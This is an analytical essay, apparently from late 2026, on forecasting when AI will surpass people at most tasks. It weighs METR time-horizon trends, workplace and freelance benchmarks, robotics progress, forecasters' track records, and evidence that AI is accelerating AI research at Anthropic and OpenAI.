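Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, 7.4 doublings would take 52 months, until mid-2029. At four months per doubling, which is closer to the recent pace, they would take 30 months, until the second half of 2027. If the projection instead starts from a 40-hour working week in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, only 2.1 doublings remain, which would take a little over seven months at 3.6 months each.

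Such a model would complete about half of the month-long software tasks in a test like METR's. If its curve had a $\beta$ of 1.4, its 80% horizon would be around two working days and would have to double another 3.3 times to reach a month.

Recent extrapolations have been too low. In January 2026, Cotra extrapolated the long-run trend to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 made that forecast seem much too conservative, and by November the reported figure was close to 40. This is evidence that the trend has lasted so far, but it can't show that the trend will last through two more doublings, let alone five.

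### The competing hypothesis

An exponential curve and the first half of an S-curve look almost the same. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fitted an S-curve at least as well. They took 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and fitted

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

where $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling that the horizon eventually approaches. Growth on such a curve is fastest halfway to the ceiling, at the inflection point, and slows from then on. They put this point at 6 June 2025, in the past.

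Their S-curve fit the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did, but they acknowledged that the comparison was unfair. They measured error in time, so missing a recent model's horizon by 20 minutes counted heavily, while a tenfold error for a model with a horizon of a few seconds hardly counted. METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so a tenfold error counted equally for any model. The S-curve also has one more adjustable number than the exponential.

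Their more interesting argument explains why growth might only look exponential. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

The first, $b$, is the base model's ability, which comes from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. The second, $r$, is the extra ability a model gains from training to reason at length. When $b$ begins to level off, growth in $r$ keeps the product rising. On this account, pretraining drove the growth until about 2024, and reasoning has driven it since. Ge and colleagues estimated that reasoning would reach its own inflection point in June 2026. Without another breakthrough of the same size, the horizon would then level off.

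Their simple curve failed almost immediately. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that fitted it closely would have a ceiling of at most about four and a half hours. Opus 4.6, released in the same month as their paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was above that ceiling. METR's switch to a larger set of tasks by then doesn't explain the jump, because when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new set, the results were generally within the old margins of error.

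The two-technology model took longer to test, because its forecast matched METR's until about July 2026. After that it predicted a plateau, but the horizon reportedly reached a working week and was still doubling every 3.6 months. So far this forecast looks wrong too, though the evidence comes from long tasks, where METR's measurements are weakest. Ge and colleagues could reply that a breakthrough has occurred since February, but they would then need a way to identify a breakthrough other than by continued growth.

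They claimed only that the data could not rule out a slowdown in progress, which is still true. METR similarly argues against S-curves because, when all the data come from the rising part of the curve, tiny differences between the fitted models produce very different predicted ceilings.

### Thousands of workplace tasks

Software is a small part of the economy, so researchers at MIT FutureTech tested many kinds of office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), they turned 6,648 tasks from the O\*NET database into about 12,000 realistic assignments and gave each one to five of 41 language models. People experienced in the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. A score of 7 meant the manager could use the answer as it was.

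Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the share of the leading models' answers that scored at least 7 rose steadily from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

The length of a task made surprisingly little difference. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve as METR and found a $\beta$ of 0.27. Using METR's published data, they got 1.08. The table shows what each slope means for a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of some given length:

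| Task length | Workplace tasks ($\beta$ = 0.27) | METR's tasks ($\beta$ = 1.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Given length | 60% | 60% |
| 10 times longer | 53% | 34% |
| 100 times longer | 47% | 15% |

On a steep curve, a better model quickly goes from failing at most tasks of a certain length to completing most of them, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. On a flat curve, the same improvement raises success a little at every length, like a rising tide. Workers might get only a year or two of warning before a crashing wave affects their tasks. They would have more warning with a rising tide, but fewer of them would find a kind of text-based work that it did not affect.

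The flat slope also makes doubling times misleading, because when task length hardly affects success, a small gain in the success rate is equivalent to an enormous gain in length. The horizon in the MIT data doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's, yet a year of that progress raises a 60% success rate only to about 68%. With METR's slope and a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would rise to about 82%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report success rates.

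The researchers considered several reasons for the difference between the slopes. METR's set includes tasks that take a few seconds, which models almost always complete, but leaving out the shortest ones only lowered $\beta$ from 1.08 to 0.99. The workers might have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. Pooling many models also mattered little, since nearly all of them had flat curves individually.

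The tasks themselves also differ. One mistake anywhere in a long program can make it fail its tests, while a training plan for new staff can contain a weak paragraph and still be usable. The MIT assignments came with all the necessary information and limited answers to 700 words. A person who takes a week to write a market report probably spends most of it gathering information, and most of that work is unnecessary when the prompt supplies the facts. The flat curve may therefore partly reflect how the researchers condensed long tasks. However, Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit could have lowered performance on the longer tasks, which would have made the curve steeper.

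The slope also varied by occupation. It was 0.29 for computing and mathematical jobs, still far below METR's, and indistinguishable from zero in roughly half the occupational groups. Legal work had the lowest success rate, at just under 50%.

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the leading models will succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks at the lowest acceptable standard. They consider this a fast scenario, because computing power may not keep growing as it has. But the newest models in their study date from 2025, and progress on tasks that are easy to check has been rapid since then. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability clearly began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are hard to check.

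The projection covers only part of human work. The researchers used GPT-4 to screen the O\*NET list and kept tasks on which it estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of a worker's time. AI could reach a 95% success rate on those tasks and still be useless for much of the rest.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two other tests compare AI's output directly with professionals' work, and their results seem at first to contradict each other. OpenAI's GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks took people about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

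In the first results, the experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects include animated videos, architectural drawings, small games and data analysis. They took the freelancers about 29 hours on average, though half took under 12. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the first round, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) reported that AI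 still failed on more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

In spring 2026, AI matched professionals most of the time on GDPval but almost never on the freelance projects. This is partly because GDPval tasks mostly call for a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models produce well. Many of the freelance projects call for a video or a 3D model, which requires an agent to use unfamiliar software and inspect the result by eye.

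The tests also treat flaws differently. In a GDPval comparison, the AI's report can win despite a mistake if the professional's report is duller or has a worse mistake. But a client who paid for an animation won't accept it with a scene missing. If a project has ten independent parts and a model does each acceptably 75% of the time, all ten will be acceptable in about 6% of projects. A model could therefore do well on one-document tasks and still fail nearly every project that combined ten of them.

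Neither score measures what share of jobs AI could do. GDPval leaves out the conversations in which a client explains what they want, and the Remote Labor Index over-represents the design and media work that people buy from freelancers online. GDPval might be more useful to an insurance office, and the Remote Labor Index to an animation studio.

### Work that calls for judgement

The spring scores predate the strongest current models, but those models also fall short on some real assignments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that staff at Epoch AI do in their jobs. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's overall index of AI capability, met the organisation's standard for an employee. Epoch AI is a small research group with demanding work, so the standard at an average office might be lower.

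METR's November update also included work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI reported a similar gap that week. Its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

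Judgement also seems to be improving, though from a lower starting point, and nobody can yet estimate a doubling time for it. METR's researchers rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below" it. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

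Many jobs also require using ordinary software, and AI has improved faster at this. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, and took about 40 minutes per task in simulated timings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so AI could have a time horizon of a month on software tasks but only a few hours, or even minutes, on other tasks.

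### Physical work

In the MIT study, AI models had their highest success rate, 69%, on tasks from installation, maintenance and repair occupations. The researchers excluded purely physical tasks, so this figure covers work such as writing up an inspection rather than physical repairs such as mending a boiler.

Driving is the physical job in which AI has advanced furthest. By February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 driverless taxi rides a week in American cities. But progress took much longer than in software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured time horizons for both self-driving and computer tasks, and found that Tesla's system improved more slowly than language models did at programming.

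Robots that handle objects are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot making espresso drinks through a whole working day, and others folding laundry and assembling boxes. Training the robots partly on their own attempts, including corrections from people, more than doubled their output on some of the hardest tasks. The company had chosen these few tasks and trained the robots on them. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested a wider range, with 50 simulated household chores such as tidying a room or preparing food. The winning system scored about 26%, including credit for partly finished chores.

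Both results are about a year old, and robots have probably improved since. But robotics still lacks the plentiful data and rapid practice that drove progress in language models. The internet has trillions of words of text but almost no records of how much force a hand applies to a stuck lid. A language model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times in an hour, but a robot that drops a plate has to wait for someone to clean up before it can try again. Simulation helps robots learn to walk more than it helps them learn to handle wet cloth or loose wiring, which are hard to simulate accurately.

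Whether AI needs to do physical work depends on how the claim is defined. Robots are irrelevant to a definition of AGI that covers only mental tasks. But if "most tasks" means most of the tasks in O\*NET, AI has to do many that involve lifting, cleaning, repairing or caring for people.

### Tasks done and results achieved

A worker who completes more tasks does not necessarily achieve more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

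One explanation is that coding is only part of the work. If it takes up a share $s$ of the effort behind a release, and AI makes it $a$ times faster while everything else stays the same, output grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/a}$$

A rise of 180% means $a$ is 2.8, and output then grows by 30% if $s$ is about 0.36. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to agree on what to build, review the code, test it and deal with whatever broke. This calculation is only an illustration, since 180% was the largest effect and some of the extra code may have been trivial or never meant for release.

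The same gap can appear in any job where AI speeds up one step. An agent may draft a hundred grant applications, but the foundation still has the same amount of money to give. The AI running the San Francisco shop completed many individual tasks, but the shop opened with no staff scheduled. Mertens and colleagues stress that they measured what AI can do once someone has collected the information it needs. Collecting that information can be slow and costly in a real company.

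A model that codes faster than any programmer has surpassed people at coding, even if releases rise only a little. But reviewing, testing and deciding what to build are tasks too. If people remain the bottleneck because they do these tasks better than AI, the small rise in releases is evidence that AI has not surpassed them at much of the job, but it isn't if the only reason is that company rules require a person's approval. To help tell which explanation is right, a firm could let agents do the reviewing and testing on a random half of its projects, and compare how often the released software failed in each half.

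### Results that would show most work is within reach

Even a year-long time horizon on programming tasks would not show that AI had surpassed people at most tasks. A more convincing test would draw several hundred tasks at random from the whole of O\*NET, including those that look unsuitable for a language model. Experienced workers and AI systems would do the same tasks under the same conditions, finding the information they needed themselves. Managers would then judge the results without knowing who produced them. If they preferred the AI's work to the median worker's on more than half of the tasks, AI would have surpassed people at most tasks in the plainest sense. The stricter definition in *Forecasting AI Progress* would require more than 90%.

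Long projects need a separate test, because a list of tasks splits them into parts. The best sign of progress on them would be a rise on the Remote Labor Index from under 5% to the rate at which clients accept work from human freelancers. That rate is certainly below 100%, and researchers should measure it on the same projects. If progress were as steep as on METR's curve, the rise could happen within a year or two. If scores on single documents kept climbing while scores on whole projects stayed near the bottom, the obstacle would be combining tasks, and further gains on short tasks would be little help in predicting when AI would overcome it.

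The test for physical work would be whether one robot system could spend a week in a few hundred homes and workshops it had never been in, doing whatever the people there asked, with no remote operator. A system could pass the other two tests, if their physical tasks were left out, and fail this one completely. It would then have surpassed people at most office work, but cleaners, nurses and electricians would still be better at much of their work.

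## How fast progress may go, and whether AI research by AI speeds it up

Even people who agree that AI will exceed humans at most tasks disagree by decades about when. Forecasters mainly survey AI researchers, pool estimates on forecasting platforms, extend past trends, or build models of how money and effort improve AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that surveys, markets and models had all moved towards earlier dates over the previous five years. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the forecasters were watching the same chatbots improve. Almost none of the long-range forecasts can be checked yet, so nobody has much of a track record on them.

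### What AI researchers expect

Surveys assume that the people who build AI can foresee how it will develop. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, of the survey that Grace and colleagues reported. The survey asks separately about every task and every occupation. VentureBeat and Sarma and colleagues give these dates for a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
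|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 2060 (37 years away) | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In one year, the task date moved 13 years earlier and the occupation date moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. The two dates were still 69 years apart, and that gap is unexplained.

Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people in which year the event will have a 50% chance of having happened, and asks others how likely it is to happen by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

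The method of combining answers also affects the date. AI Impacts turns each person's answers into a curve $F_i(t)$, the chance that the event has happened by year $t$, and averages the curves:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

Suppose three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 95%, 40% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2040. The median is 40%, so using it would give a later date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that switching to medians changes the result a lot, but its author had very little confidence that this would be an improvement. The author was much more confident that AI Impacts should publish the range of answers, because researchers disagree so widely.

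The survey's worst miss so far came in its December 2024 round. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. That was later than the 2023 forecast of 2050. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. AI has progressed unusually fast in mathematics, so the 2047 forecast for every task may be off by much less, but the miss is good evidence that AI researchers do not forecast AI reliably.

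### Platforms, trends and models of computing power

Forecasting platforms score people's estimates, or pay out on them, once the answer is known. Unlike survey respondents, forecasters therefore have a reason to be careful, though a weak one when the answer may be ten years away. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on Metaculus's AGI questions moved from about 50 years away to about five, even on questions that require robotics. But each question needs a precise test to settle it, and a machine could pass a few named tests without being able to do most human work.

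Trend extrapolation assumes that the causes of past growth will continue. To choose which curve to extend, Epoch AI fitted several to part of the data and compared how well they predicted the rest. Three of its four measures, including METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. This method can show that growth has sped up, but not how long the faster growth will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis, put the growth of the time horizon at tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate The Information reported in the autumn, so the slowdown had apparently not begun by then.

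Another method estimates how much computing power a human-level system would need and when a developer could afford it. Cotra did this in 2020 by comparing training runs with the human brain. Computing prices follow fairly regular trends, but nobody knows whether the comparison with the brain is right. Sarma and colleagues think that, because these models influence investment and policy, they should get the same hostile testing as climate models.

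### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Short-range forecasts have come due, and Todd compared many of them with what happened up to October 2026:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
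| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the speed of AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and so did Todd, whose benchmark forecasts had been faster than most. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, though many readers considered its scenario extreme when it came out in 2025. Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. The three-hour horizon in April also suggests that the 70 minutes Huxiu gave for GPT-6 Astra is too low.

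The forecasters who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen within six months took six to 18 months. Their record looks worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which grades four of five settled predictions as wrong, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and marks them only as right or wrong, so a prediction that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never comes true.

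Forecasters were much more accurate about the economy. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

This record is a weak guide to 2035. The forecasts in the table are also less independent than they look, because most of them failed for the same reason: progress stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024. If the errors of $n$ forecasts all correlate at $\rho$, they contain about as much information as

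$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.7, that is about 1.4. Anyone who always predicts rapid progress will also look good after a rapid 18 months. The record is a reason to expect benchmark scores to rise faster over the next year or two than superforecasters say, but it contains no test of whether anyone can foresee a slowdown.

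### Forecasts by laboratory leaders

The heads of the leading laboratories give some of the earliest dates. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human mental abilities. As a test, he proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

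Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a less demanding definition. His "Minimal AGI" is an agent that can do the kinds of mental task people can typically do, so it would not need to be able to discover general relativity. According to Digg, Legg said in November that there was a 65% chance of reaching it before 2028. Neither definition requires an AI to do physical work.

Both men know about unreleased systems, but they also work for a company that benefits when people expect AGI soon. If Todd's rule of thumb held over longer periods, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine years, though nobody has tested the rule beyond 18 months.

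### How AI could speed up AI research

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a machine that is better than any person at designing machines. A more modest version needs only AI that makes human researchers faster. They would then improve the AI sooner, and the improved AI would make them faster still.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers would have to be for AI to improve at twice its old rate. AI improves through better software and through more computing power for training, so its growth rate is the sum of two parts, $s$ for software and $c$ for computing power. If the total doubles while $c$ stays the same, the new software rate $s'$ is

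$$s' = 2(s + c) - c = 2s + c, \qquad \frac{s'}{s} = 2 + \frac{c}{s}$$

If computing power used to contribute 50% to 100% as much as software did, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that software progress depends on the square root of each. Without more experiments, making software progress two to three times faster would then take four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is a tenfold speed-up.

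Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold. However, in a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

Whether the process feeds on itself depends on how fast improvements get harder. Cotra's assumptions can be written as

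$$s = k\,L^{1/2}\,E^{1/2}\,A^{-\beta}$$

where $A$ is the efficiency of the software, $L$ is labour, $E$ is computing power for experiments, $k$ is a constant, and $\beta$ is how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose AI does most of the research, and its labour grows in proportion to $A$. With $E$ fixed, $s$ is then proportional to $A^{1/2-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.3, each tenfold gain in efficiency raises the rate of progress by 58%. If it is 0.7, each tenfold gain lowers the rate by 37%, and the process fades out like the one Chalmers described, in which each gain in intelligence was half the last.

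The formula probably favours acceleration, because it lets enough labour make up for any shortage of experiments. In practice, researchers who think faster still have to wait three months for a three-month training run. More computing power or better small-scale experiments could ease this limit, but not remove it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the best evidence so far on whether AI research by AI is already speeding up progress. From August to October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

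METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors.)

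Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

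The public figures are less certain than the headline "twice as fast" suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. The scores also cover only well-specified tasks, on benchmarks that Anthropic's models have increasingly saturated.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the confidential version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a securities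 filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

A rival explanation for the faster progress does not involve AI speeding up AI research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody attributed that change to AI doing research, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so they may have got the same boost later. This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together, and METR's view that other factors contributed at the start. It does not explain the redacted evidence that persuaded METR, but outsiders cannot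 judge how strong that evidence is.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The probability a model typically gives to the correct next token rose, in relative terms, by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. Under scaling laws, progress should slow instead, because each further drop in loss takes more computing power than the last.

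The break might come from a backlog of ordinary human research. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of such research at once in a model from around March 2026. The arithmetic only partly supports this. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.12, while two years of backlog plus nine months of normal progress at the old rate would lower it by about 0.06. But the old rate is an average that includes the stalled years, so the backlog could have been larger than that rate implies, and gw thinks OpenAI also had spare computing power to use.

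Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two general capability indices showed no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. The loss data are therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly, but weak evidence that its finished models are improving seven times as fast, or that AI is the reason.

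### Three scenarios for 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes three courses for AI progress as plausible between then and 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because developers run short of data or energy. It could continue at its current rate, or it could accelerate dramatically, for example if AI began to speed up AI research.

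The evidence since February is mostly against an early plateau. Time horizons kept growing past the date when Ge and colleagues expected them to level off, and the loss of OpenAI's models fell faster than before. A later slowdown is still possible because computing budgets cannot multiply forever, and developers might also slow down deliberately. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, supports working on shared measures for this but sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit.

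The capability indices and nostalgebraist's account best fit steady progress at the faster rate that began with reasoning models. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the main evidence for continuing acceleration. Pachocki also thinks AI may help produce a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. Continuing acceleration is more plausible than it was in February, but the public evidence does not yet distinguish it from a single jump that reached different companies at different times.

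Scores over the next year or so should help distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic's models got a single boost, they should keep improving at about 1.9 times the old rate. If each advance in AI is speeding up the research behind the next, the multiple should keep rising, perhaps to three or four, without faster growth in computing power. OpenAI's loss offers a similar test, because a backlog eventually runs out. A return to a slow decline in 2027 would support gw's explanation, and several more models on the steep line would be strong evidence against it.

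An experiment inside a laboratory would be better evidence about the cause. For three months, half of the research teams, chosen at random, would use the newest model and the other half would use one from six months earlier, with the same computing power for experiments. The laboratory would then compare how much each half improved training efficiency. If the teams with the newer model found many more improvements, AI would be speeding up research. If both halves found about the same number and spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, computing power would be the bottleneck.

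If progress reached a plateau, several new models in a row would use much more computing power but perform little better. To detect this, researchers would need new, private tests rather than ones on which models already score near the maximum. They would also need to know how much developers had spent on training, to tell a technical limit from a deliberate pause.

To support the claim about most tasks, the same tests would have to include physical work and work that a program cannot check. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration only on well-specified tasks. If the rate of improvement on those tasks doubled again while judgement and physical work improved at the same rate as before, AI would be speeding up AI research without bringing most human work within its reach much sooner.
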